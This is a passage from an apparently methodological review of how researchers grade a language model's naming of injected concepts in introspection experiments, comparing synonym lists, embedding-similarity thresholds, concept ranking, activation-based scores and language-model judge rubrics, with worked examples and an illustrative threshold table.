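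The number of wrong guesses that a listed word lets through also depends on how often the model says that word regardless of the injection. "Fruit" is one of Lederman and Mahowald's targets, and any list that included narrower terms would accept "apple" for it. "Apple" was by far Qwen3-235B's most common wrong name, so if the model guessed the same way on the "fruit" trials, this entry would cause about three quarters of its wrong guesses to be marked correct. Accepting "dog" for "puppy", another target, would have a smaller effect, since "dog" made up 6.0% of the wrong names. Before adding a common word to a list, a researcher should check how often the model gives it for unrelated targets.

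### Fixing the list before reading the answers

Updating a synonym list after reviewing only the answers that the program rejected biases the result upward. A researcher might see "star patterns" marked wrong for "constellations" and add the phrase. Each such addition may be reasonable, but wrong names that the program accepted stay accepted because the researcher doesn't review them, so the measured rate can only go up.

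Reading the answers first also makes doubtful words look better than they are. Few people asked in advance to list other words for "all caps" would write "loudness", but after seeing a model give that answer, it's easy to find a reason why it fits. The list is then based on what this model happened to say, so a second model that chose different but equally good words would score lower.

The list should therefore be finished before anyone reads the answers, ideally by someone who will not run the experiment. If that leaves too many gaps, researchers can revise the list using answers for one set of targets, then freeze the rules and report results for another set. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues split their concepts in this way to choose the layer and strength for each model, using 50 for selection and 100 for testing. Gemma-3-27B succeeded on 38.0% of the selection concepts and 33.0% of the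 test concepts. Chance could explain the difference, but choosing settings on the selection concepts would also tend to inflate the first figure.

For synonym lists, splitting the data by concept helps only with general rules, such as whether to accept broader terms, because a researcher can't learn the synonyms of "lightning" from answers about "bread". Researchers can put words they find later in a second, clearly labelled list and report the rates under both lists.

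### Naming in models trained to detect injections

None of the main concept-injection studies appears to have graded names with a synonym list. Most used a language-model judge, and some of those also used string matching.

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, came closest to using a grader based on lists of phrases, but they used it for detection. They trained seven open models to report injections, then tested them on 121 concepts absent from the training data. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest detection rate, 95.5%, and named the concept on 71.2% of trials. Gemma 2 9B named it more often, on 78.2%.

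Two graders marked every answer. One was a program with 13 patterns for claims of detection, such as "I detect" and "foreign concept", and 14 for denials. The other was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which also recorded the concept the answer named. When available, GPT-4o-mini's verdict took priority over the program's. Rivera and Africa say the model could catch near misses, such as "affection" for "love".

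The paper reports more than 99% agreement between the two graders and a hand check of 200 answers. In that check, the labels agreed on 97% of the answers marked as detections and 99% of the rest. The three errors in the first group came from phrases like "I detect nothing", which contain the wording of a detection claim but deny detecting anything. These results are good for detection, but they don't include an error rate for naming. The 71.2% figure counts both exact names and any near misses the judge accepted.

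The researchers could easily have added an exact-match rate for many of the answers, because they had trained the models on fixed sentences such as "I detect an injected thought about {concept}." A program could read the concept from the end of the sentence. But some of the test concepts would have been hard to grade strictly. For example, "chemical names" would be a fair answer for "IUPAC nomenclature", the standard system for naming chemical compounds. And 65 of the 121 concepts are words from 13 languages other than English, so the researchers would have had to decide whether an English translation counts as a match.

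## Embedding similarity with a threshold

A synonym list covers only the words someone thought to add. An embedding model can compare any two words or phrases, so it can score "star patterns" against "constellations" even if nobody expected that answer. The researcher then accepts every name that scores above a chosen threshold. This saves a lot of work, but the score reflects how related two words are, not whether one is a correct name for the other.

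### Scoring a name against the target

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Older word embeddings, such as word2vec and GloVe, give each word one fixed list, based on the words that tend to appear near it. "Crane" therefore has a single embedding that mixes the bird with the machine. Sentence-embedding models produce one list for a whole phrase or passage. A popular small one is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, or MiniLM for short.

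The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so only their directions affect the cosine. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions.

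If e(n) is the embedding of the name and e(t) that of the target, the grader's rule is:

correct if cos(e(n), e(t)) ≥ τ, otherwise incorrect

Here τ is the threshold. Researchers use similar scores on related tasks. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys methods for describing a model's internal parts in words and presents cosine similarity to a known label as a straightforward automatic test. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) grades students' answers by their similarity to a reference answer.

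However, no published concept-injection study appears to have graded names with a cosine threshold. Ferrara (2026) came close in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a framework that alters part of a model's computation and asks the model what changed. For one of its five questions, it combines exact matching, category matching and embedding similarity. Ferrara warns that similarity gives "credit for sounding right" and adds human checks, but he had not yet scored that question. *WaXup* (2026), a study of introspection training, compares predicted and true labels by cosine but rescales the scores to between 1 and 5 instead of applying a threshold. The evidence on thresholds therefore comes from other tasks, and nobody knows the error rates for targets like "secrecy".

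### Extracting the name first

Unless the model answered in a fixed form, the grader has to extract the few words that name the thought before scoring them. A second language model can do this. Rivera and Africa used GPT-4o-mini.

The extractor should not be given the target. If it is told that the target is "poetry", it might extract only the second guess from the answer "language itself, or perhaps poetry?" Scoring only the closest of several names in an answer rewards a model for listing many guesses, because each guess is another chance to pass the threshold.

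Some answers are lost at this stage. Lederman and Mahowald wanted to compare Qwen3-235B's wrong names with published word ratings, but they could extract a concept and find ratings for it for only 3,426 of the 4,733 wrong names. Some of the others may have been lost because the ratings were missing.

Embedding the whole answer avoids having to extract the name, but it creates a worse problem, because every answer discusses injected thoughts and much of its embedding reflects that subject rather than the name. The denial that mentions a calm ocean would also score fairly close to "ocean".

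*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) shows how strongly topic can affect embedding similarity. It compared models' descriptions of people and projects with correct descriptions. The average similarity was 0.88 when the model recognised the person or project and 0.80 when it did not, and the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist scored well because it was still about computer science.

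Wrong answers can also score higher when the texts are longer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, short answers that a language-model judge marked wrong had an average MiniLM similarity of 0.284 to the correct answer. When models had to reconstruct a whole exam question, the rejected attempts averaged 0.431 and the accepted ones 0.571. A threshold of 0.4 would reject the average wrong short answer but accept the average wrong reconstruction.

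*Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) found that embedding similarity correlated better with human scores when it was computed from explicit descriptions of students' work rather than literal transcriptions. The correlations were still too small to support grading without human supervision.

### Setting the threshold from labelled pairs

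To set a threshold, researchers need a sample of names paired with their targets, and a person to label each name correct or wrong without seeing its similarity score. The wrong names should include near misses, such as "thunder" for "lightning". If they are all as unrelated to their targets as "apple" is to "lightning", almost any threshold will appear to work.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not results from an experiment. They assume 200 labelled pairs, 50 with correct names and 150 with wrong ones.

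| Threshold | Wrong names accepted, of 150 | False acceptance rate | Correct names rejected, of 50 | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 30 | 20% | 2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10% | 5 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4% | 10 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2% | 20 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 32 | 64% |

Plotting the false acceptance rate against the false rejection rate gives a curve with one point for each threshold. Raising the threshold moves along the curve toward fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. Only a better embedding model can bring the whole curve closer to the corner where both rates are zero, so the plot is also a good way to choose between embedding models.

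The two rates are equal at 0.5, but 0.6 produces fewer mistakes in total (16 against 20). Another common choice is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of accepted names that are correct with the share of correct names that are accepted. In the table, F1 is also highest at 0.6. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) used F1 to choose a threshold of 0.80 for detecting duplicate questions.

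Neither threshold gives the right success rate. At 0.5 the grader accepts 60 names although only 50 are correct, and at 0.6 it accepts 46.

The error also depends on how often the tested model is right. Suppose a weaker model gives 10 correct names and 190 wrong ones, and the grader's error rates stay the same. At a threshold of 0.5, the grader would accept 9 correct names and 19 wrong ones, for a total of 28, nearly three times the true number of successes. This is realistic, since only about one in nineteen of Qwen3-VL-8B's reported injections came with the exact word. A threshold of 0.7 would be much safer for such a model.

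### Why one threshold does not fit every study

Embedding models differ in the range of scores they produce. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) measured this while studying systems that reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. Random pairs of questions had an average cosine similarity of about 0 with MiniLM and 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base, depending on the dataset. A threshold of 0.55 was sensible for MiniLM but accepted nearly every pair under gte-base, where the equivalent threshold was 0.85.

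Software still often ships with a fixed threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined thresholds in real systems and found values from 0.30 to 0.95. LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, uses 0.8 by default to decide whether an answer is correct. Under gte-base, two unrelated questions score only slightly lower than that.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) proposes converting each model's cosines to a scale of human similarity ratings. After conversion, one threshold selected pairs of similar quality across six embedding models. But the scale depends on the ratings used to build it, including whether the raters counted association as similarity. The conversion also preserves the order of the scores, so if "thunder" scores above "thunderbolt" for "lightning" before it, it still will afterward.

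The same embedding model can need a new threshold if the researcher changes the text around the name. *SEFORA* (2026) compared automatic similarity scores with human ones for teachers' feedback on essays. MiniLM's correlation with the human scores was below 0.3. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only with an added phrase describing the text as instructor feedback. *WaXup* added an instruction to judge whether two topics belong to the same domain and subject matter. That may suit its own labels, but for injected concepts it would raise the score of "weather" as an answer for "lightning".

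The right threshold may also differ between concrete and abstract targets, although no published study appears to have tested this for injected concepts. A fixed threshold accepts every word within the same angle of the target, but words are not evenly spread. "Sadness" has many close neighbours, including "grief" and "sorrow", which a grader might accept, and "happiness", which it should not. The neighbours of "trumpets" are mostly other instruments, which are wrong answers. A threshold low enough to accept "sorrow" for "sadness" might therefore accept "violin" for "trumpets". The best safeguard is to label enough pairs of each type to draw separate error curves.

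### Opposites, associates and common words

Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites share many contexts. People write about hot and cold weather in nearly the same sentences. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on building a large graph of Turkish synonyms, reviews evidence that opposites such as "hot" and "cold", and members of one category such as "cat" and "dog", can score as high as true synonyms. Later studies found the same problem in modern embedding models. A grader with any threshold low enough to accept a good synonym could therefore also accept "war" for "peace".

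Word frequency can push scores the other way. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine understates the similarity of common words relative to human judgments, even after they controlled for words with several meanings. They used BERT, an older language model that produces a different embedding for a word in each sentence. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) attributes the effect to common words having longer embeddings (larger L2 norms). If newer sentence-embedding models share this bias, a fixed threshold would be stricter on "water" than on "dirigibles". It is uncertain whether they do, because names in concept injection are usually isolated words or short phrases rather than words in full sentences.

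### Ranking the target among the study's concepts

Instead of asking whether a name is close enough to the target, a grader can ask whether it is closer to the target than to any other concept in the study. If C is the set of study concepts, the target's rank is:

rank(t) = 1 + the number of concepts c in C with cos(e(n), e(c)) > cos(e(n), e(t))

The grader accepts the name if the target ranks first. This method needs no threshold, and an embedding model that gives all pairs high scores doesn't affect the result, because only the order of the scores matters. Ranking also tests whether a name distinguishes the target from the alternatives. The grader can accept "weather" for at most one of "lightning", "snow" and "frosts", whichever is closest, unless two of them tie.

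Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used this method with MiniLM and 150 concepts, so a random guess would succeed on about 0.7% of trials. When they graded Gemma-3-27B's answers against unrelated concepts from the study, none matched. The method is therefore good at rejecting arbitrary names, but it is much worse at rejecting words that are merely associated with the correct concept, because some concept is always nearest to the answer, however distant it is. It accepted "loyalty" as a match for "dog", presumably because none of the other 149 concepts was closer to "loyalty".

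In the human check of 307 pairs, MiniLM accepted 96% of the correct names, but only 64% of the names it accepted were correct. The sample had 83 correct names and 224 wrong ones, so MiniLM accepted about 45 wrong names, a false acceptance rate of roughly 20%. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary answers, because half the sample came from answers that at least one automatic grader had accepted.

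These errors affected some results much more than others. Under exact matching, Gemma-3-27B's success rate was 28 percentage points higher when it was asked about injected thoughts than when it was asked for the first word that came to mind. Under MiniLM, the two rates were 34.7% and 15.3%, a gap of about 19 points. Asking for the first word elicits associations, and MiniLM counted many of them as correct. The researchers therefore used stricter graders for that comparison.

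The result also depends on which concepts are in the study. Lederman and Mahowald's list includes both "youth" and "youths", so if the target was "youths" and the model answered "youth", the wrong entry would rank first. Researchers should merge such pairs before ranking. They could require a minimum cosine as well as first place, which might exclude "loyalty" for "dog", but they would then have to set a threshold again.

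### Using the tested model's own activations

A researcher might prefer to measure similarity inside the tested model, by building a vector for the named word and comparing it with the injected one:

cos(v(n), v(t))

Measuring similarity with the tested model's own representations makes the grading circular, although it avoids relying on an outside embedding model that may organise concepts differently. The injection already pushes the model towards words close to v(t), so a grader that rewards this closeness will tend to approve whatever the injection caused the model to write. A high score would show that the injection influenced the answer, but the answer could still be the wrong name for the target.

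The vectors also measure meaning imprecisely. Macar and colleagues found that the cosines between their 500 concept vectors averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. If these values are roughly normally distributed, about one pair in twenty exceeds 0.5, so a typical concept would have about 25 others above that threshold. Some of this similarity will reflect shared style, such as formality. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine poorly distinguished synonyms from opposites inside language models. In Pythia, a family of open models, the cosines of synonyms and opposites differed modestly at the input layer, but this difference disappeared in later layers.

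Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a pair of models in which one describes an activation in English and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. He scored descriptions by how well the reconstructed activation matched the original. The true description scored higher than descriptions of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent alternatives with one false claim only 60.2% of the time in a test with 35 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. Similarly, an embedding similarity grader might easily reject "apple" when the correct concept is "lightning" but struggle to reject "thunder".

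Activation scores are more useful when the correct answer is set independently of the activations. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave models puzzles that required an unstated intermediate concept, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". They ranked candidate concepts by how well each matched the model's activations. The better of their two versions of this method placed the intended concept in the top ten on 54.5% of puzzles. Because the puzzle determined the correct concept, the researchers could detect when the activations gave a wrong answer. In concept injection, the equivalent check compares the name the model gives with the target word, using a measure that does not depend on the tested model.

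## Language-model judges and their instructions

Unlike a word search or a similarity score, a language model can read a whole answer, including its hedges, denials and changes of mind. Most of the main concept-injection studies therefore use one as the grader. The rules for a correct name are then written in English, and the results depend on how the judge interprets phrases such as "closely related".

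The researcher writes a template with gaps for the question, the tested model's answer and, usually, the target word. For each trial, a program fills the gaps, sends the text to the judge and reads a label, such as YES or NO, from the reply. The published studies differ in their judge, rubric wording and number of labels.

| Study | Judge | Models tested | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude models | One for coherence, and one for detection, order and naming together |
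| Macar and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Mainly Gemma3-27B | One for coherent detection, one for detection, order and naming together, and one for naming after a forced start |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Claude 3 Haiku | Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B | Six separate fields |
| Hahami and colleagues, first version | GPT-5-nano | Llama 3.1 8B | One for each criterion, from separate judge prompts |

### Detection before naming

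A trial in Lindsey's main experiment succeeds only if the answer passes two judge prompts. The first tests whether the answer is coherent, meaning that it makes sense, responds to the question and avoids hallucinations. The second tests whether the model claims to notice an injected thought and then identifies it correctly. Another prompt, which doesn't include the target word, tests only whether the model claims to notice an injected thought.

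The naming prompt requires the model to say that it noticed a thought about the target word "(or a closely related concept), rather than some other concept". A thought about something unrelated fails. These two rules don't settle how to grade a name that is related to the target but not closely, such as "weather" for "lightning". Another line of the rubric accepts a thought "being related to" the target, without "closely", so a judge could justify either passing or failing such a name.

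The sample answers don't show the judge how to grade a name that is only related to the target. Every acceptable sample contains the target word itself, and the only sample with a wrong name has a placeholder for an unrelated concept.

The rubric is much more explicit about order. An answer fails if the model claims detection only after writing the target word "or a closely related word". The claim may come before the word or together with it, but an answer that opens with the word fails automatically. Lindsey repeats this rule and illustrates it with several failed answers.

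The rubric also covers how the model presents the concept. It accepts hedging, even with an ellipsis before the word and a question mark after it. It also accepts a statement that the model feels drawn to the idea, although this doesn't mention an injection. But "Yes, I detect a {word}" fails, because it suggests that the model perceives an object rather than a thought. The model made this kind of error under a strong injection of "dust", when it described a speck of dust as if it could see one.

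Lindsey cut off the answers in his systematic trials at 100 tokens, so the judge could receive an answer that stopped before it named anything. In the "poetry" example, the target is the 49th word. A wordier answer could have reached the limit before the target and failed for reasons unrelated to introspection. His rubric for a different experiment includes a warning that the answer may be incomplete, but the naming rubric doesn't.

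### Naming after a forced start

Macar and colleagues reused Lindsey's naming rubric almost word for word, changing only the format of the final verdict. Their judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Using the same text makes the two studies easier to compare, but their grading may still differ because another judge may interpret "closely related" more strictly or loosely.

The detection rubric requires coherence. A bare "Yes" passes, but repetitive output such as "violent crash violent violent violent" fails. The naming rubric has no such rule. Judging by the wording alone, a garbled answer that fails the detection rubric could still pass the naming rubric, so a trial should count as a success only if the answer passes both.

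Their third rubric is for forced identification, in which the researchers begin the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model continue. In the judge prompt, they explain that the model had no choice about claiming detection and that the continuation may be incomplete or awkward. The judge decides only whether the continuation mentions the target or a closely related concept.

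This rubric is more lenient than Lindsey's in two ways. It has no rule about order, because the researchers have already written the claim. It also accepts a mention of the concept, whereas Lindsey's rubric requires the model to present the concept as the content of the thought. An answer such as "garlic or something related to it" passes. The judge must fail "I don't know", garbled text and a list of unrelated concepts that omits the target, but a list that includes the target would apparently pass.

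Forced identification can show that a model is able to name a concept it would not have reported. Macar and colleagues studied internal features that push Gemma3-27B towards answering "No". An injection normally makes these features less active, which allows the model to say "Yes". When the researchers reset up to 200 of these features to the activity they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

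Detection was highest for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification kept rising towards the late layers. A late injection passes through few layers before it affects the next word, so this pattern fits the idea that the vector makes the model more likely to output the concept's name. A high rate of forced identification is therefore weak evidence of introspection, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

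Forced identification is also not directly comparable with naming in ordinary answers. Among ordinary answers that claimed detection, the share with a correct name ranged from 46.9% for concepts that Gemma seldom detected to 66.1% for those it detected at least 90% of the time. Only the rubric for ordinary answers can fail an answer because of its order, so part of any difference between these figures and the 57.7% for forced identification could come from the rubrics.

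For some of their tests, Macar and colleagues didn't use a judge. They fixed the start of the model's answer and measured the probability it assigned to different forms of the target word as the next token. This is a strict measure of forced identification, because probability assigned to "food" doesn't raise the score for "bread". It also takes less compute, since the model doesn't have to write an answer. But it misses synonyms and correct names that come a few words later.

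Lindsey also tested naming without detection, by asking models what they were thinking about without mentioning injections. The judge had to decide whether the model described itself as thinking about the target "or something closely related to it", and a passing mention wasn't enough. He considers successes on this test less impressive than those in the main experiment, because a simple impulse to talk about the concept could explain them.

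### Six fields and a very lenient rule

Lederman and Mahowald used one long prompt and asked Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to fill in six fields for each answer:

- whether the answer is coherent, garbled, off topic or hallucinated, or denies that the model can introspect at all
- whether the model claims detection, denies it, is uncertain or doesn't say
- whether the target word appears
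- whether the identification is correct, wrong or vague
- whether the claim comes before the concept, after it or together with it
- whether the model shows awareness that the concept is in its thoughts

The fourth field contains the instruction "Be VERY lenient". The judge should accept singular and plural forms, broader and narrower terms, associates such as "weather" for "lightning", and "anything in the same semantic neighborhood". It should mark a name wrong only if its meaning is unrelated to the target, as with "apple" for "algorithms".

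Under this rubric, unlike Lindsey's, nearly every doubtful case counts as correct. That probably makes the judge more consistent, but it also makes a correct label much less informative, since "apple" would count as correct for "lemon", "cherry" and "banana", all of which are targets in the study.

Under the rubric, a judge that marks a name wrong must also write down what the model named. This requirement let Lederman and Mahowald count the thousands of "apple" answers from the judge's output. The rubric has no matching instruction for correct names, so the fourth field doesn't distinguish "lightning" from "weather". To distinguish them, a researcher would also have to look at the third field, which records whether the target word appears.

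A later experiment used a second rubric to find out when each decision becomes clear. The judge received the first few words of an answer, then progressively more, and labeled detection and identification as definite or not yet settled. This rubric accepts synonyms, subtypes, members of the same category and anything "clearly related". It doesn't mention loose associates and contains no instruction to be very lenient, so the same name could be graded correct in one experiment and wrong in the other.

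They applied the second rubric to 2,915 coherent answers from Qwen3-235B at one layer and strength. In many answers, the detection decision was clear from the first token. Wrong names came next, and correct names came later and were fairly rare. This order probably doesn't depend much on exactly which names the judge counts as "clearly related", although a stricter judge might have found even fewer correct names.

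### The same answers under each rubric

The table applies the rubrics to several answers, with verdicts inferred from the rubrics' wording rather than taken from the judge models. The answers "privacy", "weather" and "apple" are invented, and each follows a clear claim of detection. The third column also covers the main rubric of Macar and colleagues, which has the same text. The fourth column shows what the verdict would be if the name had come after the forced start.

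| Target | Answer | Lindsey | Forced identification, Macar and colleagues | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy | "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy" | Probably yes | Probably yes | Correct name, but uncertain detection |
| secrecy | privacy | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Correct |
| poetry | "language itself, or perhaps poetry?" | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| lightning | weather | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Correct |
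| lemon | apple | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Correct |
| amphitheaters | A denial, the word, then a claim | No | Yes, for the name alone | Correct name, with the concept first |

"Privacy" alone is harder to grade than the full secrecy answer, which also includes "concealment". Almost any judge would accept "concealment" as close enough to "secrecy", and it makes the rest of the list look better. "Privacy" is a neighbouring concept, so a judge using Lindsey's rubric could reasonably accept it as closely related or reject it as "some other concept". Lederman and Mahowald's judge should readily accept it.

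Lederman and Mahowald's rubric is very lenient about names, but the full secrecy answer could do worse under it than under Lindsey's because their study is strict about detection. In that answer, Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed something that "might be an injected thought". Lederman and Mahowald's prompt gives "I might be detecting something" as an example of uncertainty. The judge can still label the name correct, but in their reported results they classify names only in answers that explicitly claim detection. Lindsey's rubric accepts "I think I detect" as a claim, so this answer would probably succeed in his experiment and be excluded from their reported results.

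The poetry answer passes under every rubric, because it gives the target word after a claim and the rubrics accept hedging. But none of the rubrics limits the number of concepts a model can name. A model that answered "music, the sea, or perhaps poetry" could reasonably pass, although two of its three guesses were wrong. Lindsey's phrase "rather than some other concept" might lead a strict judge to reject a long list, but it doesn't clearly forbid one. A simple fix would be to grade only the first concept named, or the one the model says is most likely.

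The amphitheaters answer shows how much the treatment of order matters. It fails under Lindsey's rubric, and one of his sample failures has almost exactly the same form. In Lederman and Mahowald's prompt, a sample answer that begins "algorithms...wait" is labeled "correct" for identification and "concept first" for order. They describe classifying answers by coherence, detection and identification, but not by order. Their rate of correct identification can therefore include answers that Lindsey would have failed, which is a reason not to compare the two rates directly.

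### A wider reading can also fail more answers

It is natural to assume that a generous reading of "closely related" can only raise the success rate. In Lindsey's rubric, however, the phrase does two jobs. Let R be the set of words that the judge considers closely related to the target, including the target itself. An answer passes only if

- the name it gives for the thought is in R, and
- no word in R appears before the claim of detection.

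If the judge adds words to R, more names satisfy the first condition, but fewer answers satisfy the second.

Macar and colleagues present one of Gemma's answers as a successful detection, but its grade could depend on how the judge's instructions are read. After an injection of "garlic", the model wrote, "I detect an incredibly pungent and slightly pungent little fellow!" It then said that it detected an injected thought about garlic. The answer passes under a narrow reading, which treats "pungent" as an ordinary adjective, because the claim comes before "garlic". A wide reading would treat "pungent" as closely related to garlic, and the answer could then fail because that word comes before the explicit claim, even though the model goes on to give the exact word.

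A judge might pass the answer by treating the opening "I detect" as the claim. But the model says it detects a "fellow", not a thought, which resembles the sample answer that fails for describing a physical object. Reasonable people could disagree about the verdict, and a small change in the rubric's wording might change it.

Suppose 100 coherent answers all claim detection. Twenty-six give the exact word after the claim. Of these 26, two also give a synonym of the target before the claim, and another four give an associate before it. Six other answers name a synonym after the claim, eight name an associate after it, and the remaining 60 name something unrelated.

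| What the judge treats as closely related | Names accepted | Accepted names that fail on order | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact word | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Synonyms as well | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| Associates as well | 40 | 6 | 34 |

The widest reading adds only eight successes to the narrowest one because it counts 14 related names but excludes six exact ones. If more of the exact answers had begun with a related name, the wider reading could have lowered the total. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the judge was strict about names.

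The solution is to use different standards for naming and for order. A study might accept synonyms and associates as names, but fail an answer on order only if the target word or a clear synonym came before the claim. There is a good argument for a wider order rule, since a model that has already written "pungent" might infer garlic from its own text. But accepting more names is not in itself a reason to widen the order rule.

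### One verdict or several fields

Lindsey's naming rubric produces a single YES or NO, so a NO can mean that the model denied the injection, named the wrong concept or named the concept before claiming to detect it. If an answer fails the naming prompt but passes his separate prompt for the claim, the model did claim detection. The two verdicts can't show whether the problem was the name, the order or the way the model presented the concept.

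These failures mean different things. A model that names the wrong concept may have noticed the injection without any access to its content, while one that gives the right name too early may have learned of the injection by reading its own words. If 15 of 50 answers claimed detection but failed the naming prompt, a researcher would have to reread those 15 to learn how many failed in each way.

Separate fields provide this information directly and let a reader apply a different definition of success without rerunning the judge. With Lederman and Mahowald's six fields, for example, a researcher could drop every answer in which the concept came first, or count only the correct names in answers where the target word appeared. The second rate would still include an answer that mentioned the target in passing and named something related, but it would be much closer to strict grading.

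Collecting several labels for each answer can also expose mistakes. An answer that passes Lindsey's naming prompt should also pass his prompt for the claim, because the naming prompt accepts a correct name only if the model claims to notice the thought. If the judge returns NO for the claim and YES for the name, at least one verdict is probably wrong. With six fields, a program can check whether the target word appears whenever the judge marks it as present. These checks find only some errors, but they take almost no compute and need no human labels.

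Lederman and Mahowald's judge fills in all six fields in one reply, using a prompt that includes the target word. The target could therefore affect its grades for whether the answer is coherent and whether the model claims detection. If the target is "bread", for example, an answer that keeps mentioning bread and baking might be more likely to be graded as a detection than if the prompt had left the target out. Lindsey's prompt for the claim and Macar and colleagues' detection prompt avoid this by omitting the target.

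Separate judge prompts introduce a different problem if an answer has to pass all of them. The first version of Hahami and colleagues' paper used this method, with a YES or NO for each criterion and success only if all the relevant verdicts were YES. Suppose there are four criteria, and the judge wrongly fails a good answer on each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a fully correct answer passes with probability

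0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so about 19% of the real successes fail. An answer that is wrong on exactly one criterion gets through only if the judge makes a mistake there and none on the other three. If the judge also passes wrong answers 5% of the time, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 4%. Requiring every verdict to be YES therefore makes the grading stricter overall, even if each rubric is lenient. In practice, the errors would probably not be independent, since a confusing answer may mislead the judge on every criterion.

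The later version of the paper avoids free-form naming. It compares the model's next-token scores for "YES" and "NO", or for the numbers of the sentences in the prompt. Hahami and colleagues left names out because of causal bypassing, not because names are hard to grade.

### Leniency and agreement with people

The closest well-studied task is grading short factual answers. Thakur and colleagues, who also tested the simple word search described earlier, compared language-model judges with people on this task. Only the largest and best judges agreed reasonably well with people, and even these gave overall scores that could differ from the human ones by up to five percentage points. The judges tended to be lenient, and the length and complexity of the instructions affected their verdicts.

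An error of five points would matter a great deal in concept injection, because it would be more than a third of the highest rate of correct identification in Lederman and Mahowald's first experiment (13.9%). The error may be a different size there, since the judges and the task are different. But factual questions usually have a clear answer, whereas "closely related" has no agreed boundary, so concept names are unlikely to be easier to grade, at least for abstract targets.

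Judges seem to grade one-word answers well when the targets are simple. The judge that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used agreed almost perfectly with exact matching, but that agreement doesn't show how well a judge would grade an answer of several sentences when the target is "secrecy".

Lederman and Mahowald describe their judge as "sometimes overly permissive", which is why they switched to string matching for one experiment. It isn't clear how much of the permissiveness came from the judge model, Claude 3 Haiku, and how much from the instruction to be very lenient. They could separate the two by regrading the same answers, first using the same judge with a stricter rubric and then using a stronger judge with the original rubric.

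### Judges that know the expected answer

The naming rubrics in all three papers give the judge the target word. That is hard to avoid if the judge has to decide whether a name matches it, but it can lead the judge to search the answer for support, which is easy to find in a long answer. The poetry answer also mentions language, meaning, rhythm and "musical qualities". A generous judge could have pointed to the musical qualities if the target had been "harmonies", another of Lindsey's concepts, or to language and meaning if it had been "information".

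The safest approach is to extract the name without revealing the target, as with embeddings, and then show the judge only the name and the target. The judge still has to decide whether "privacy" and "secrecy" match, but anyone can see which two words it compared.

### Related models and repeated runs

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models can score their own writing higher than other writing that people consider equally good. This could affect Lindsey's study, which tested only Claude models and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Sonnet 4 was also one of the tested models, so it graded its own answers. The other studies in the first table used a judge from a different company than the models it graded.

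This is probably a small problem for Lindsey's main result. The judge answered specific questions rather than rating writing quality, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 performed best, not the judge. A more plausible concern is that related models make similar associations. If one Claude model associates capital letters with shouting, another may be more likely to accept that connection when grading. Regrading the same answers with another company's model would show whether this affects the results.

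A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. Macar and colleagues list this noise, along with random variation in Gemma's answers, as a reason their detection rates for individual concepts vary. They ran 100 trials per concept, which reduces the effect, but it could be larger in a smaller experiment. Suppose 10 of 50 answers are borderline, and the judge accepts each half the time. The number of successes then has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6, so the success rate varies by about three percentage points even though the answers are the same.

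Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict reduces noise but doesn't correct leniency. If the judge accepts "weather" for "lightning" 70% of the time, the majority accepts it with probability 3(0.7)² − 2(0.7)³, or about 78%. If "weather" is a wrong answer, the majority verdict is therefore wrong more often than a single run.

Companies also update and retire their models, so another group may be unable to repeat the grading with the same judge. Researchers should record the judge's exact version and publish the tested model's answers and the judge's full replies. Lindsey and, separately, Macar and colleagues let the judge reason before giving a verdict. Readers could use this reasoning to see whether the judge rejected an answer because of the concept it named or the order of its statements.

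### Human checks in the published studies

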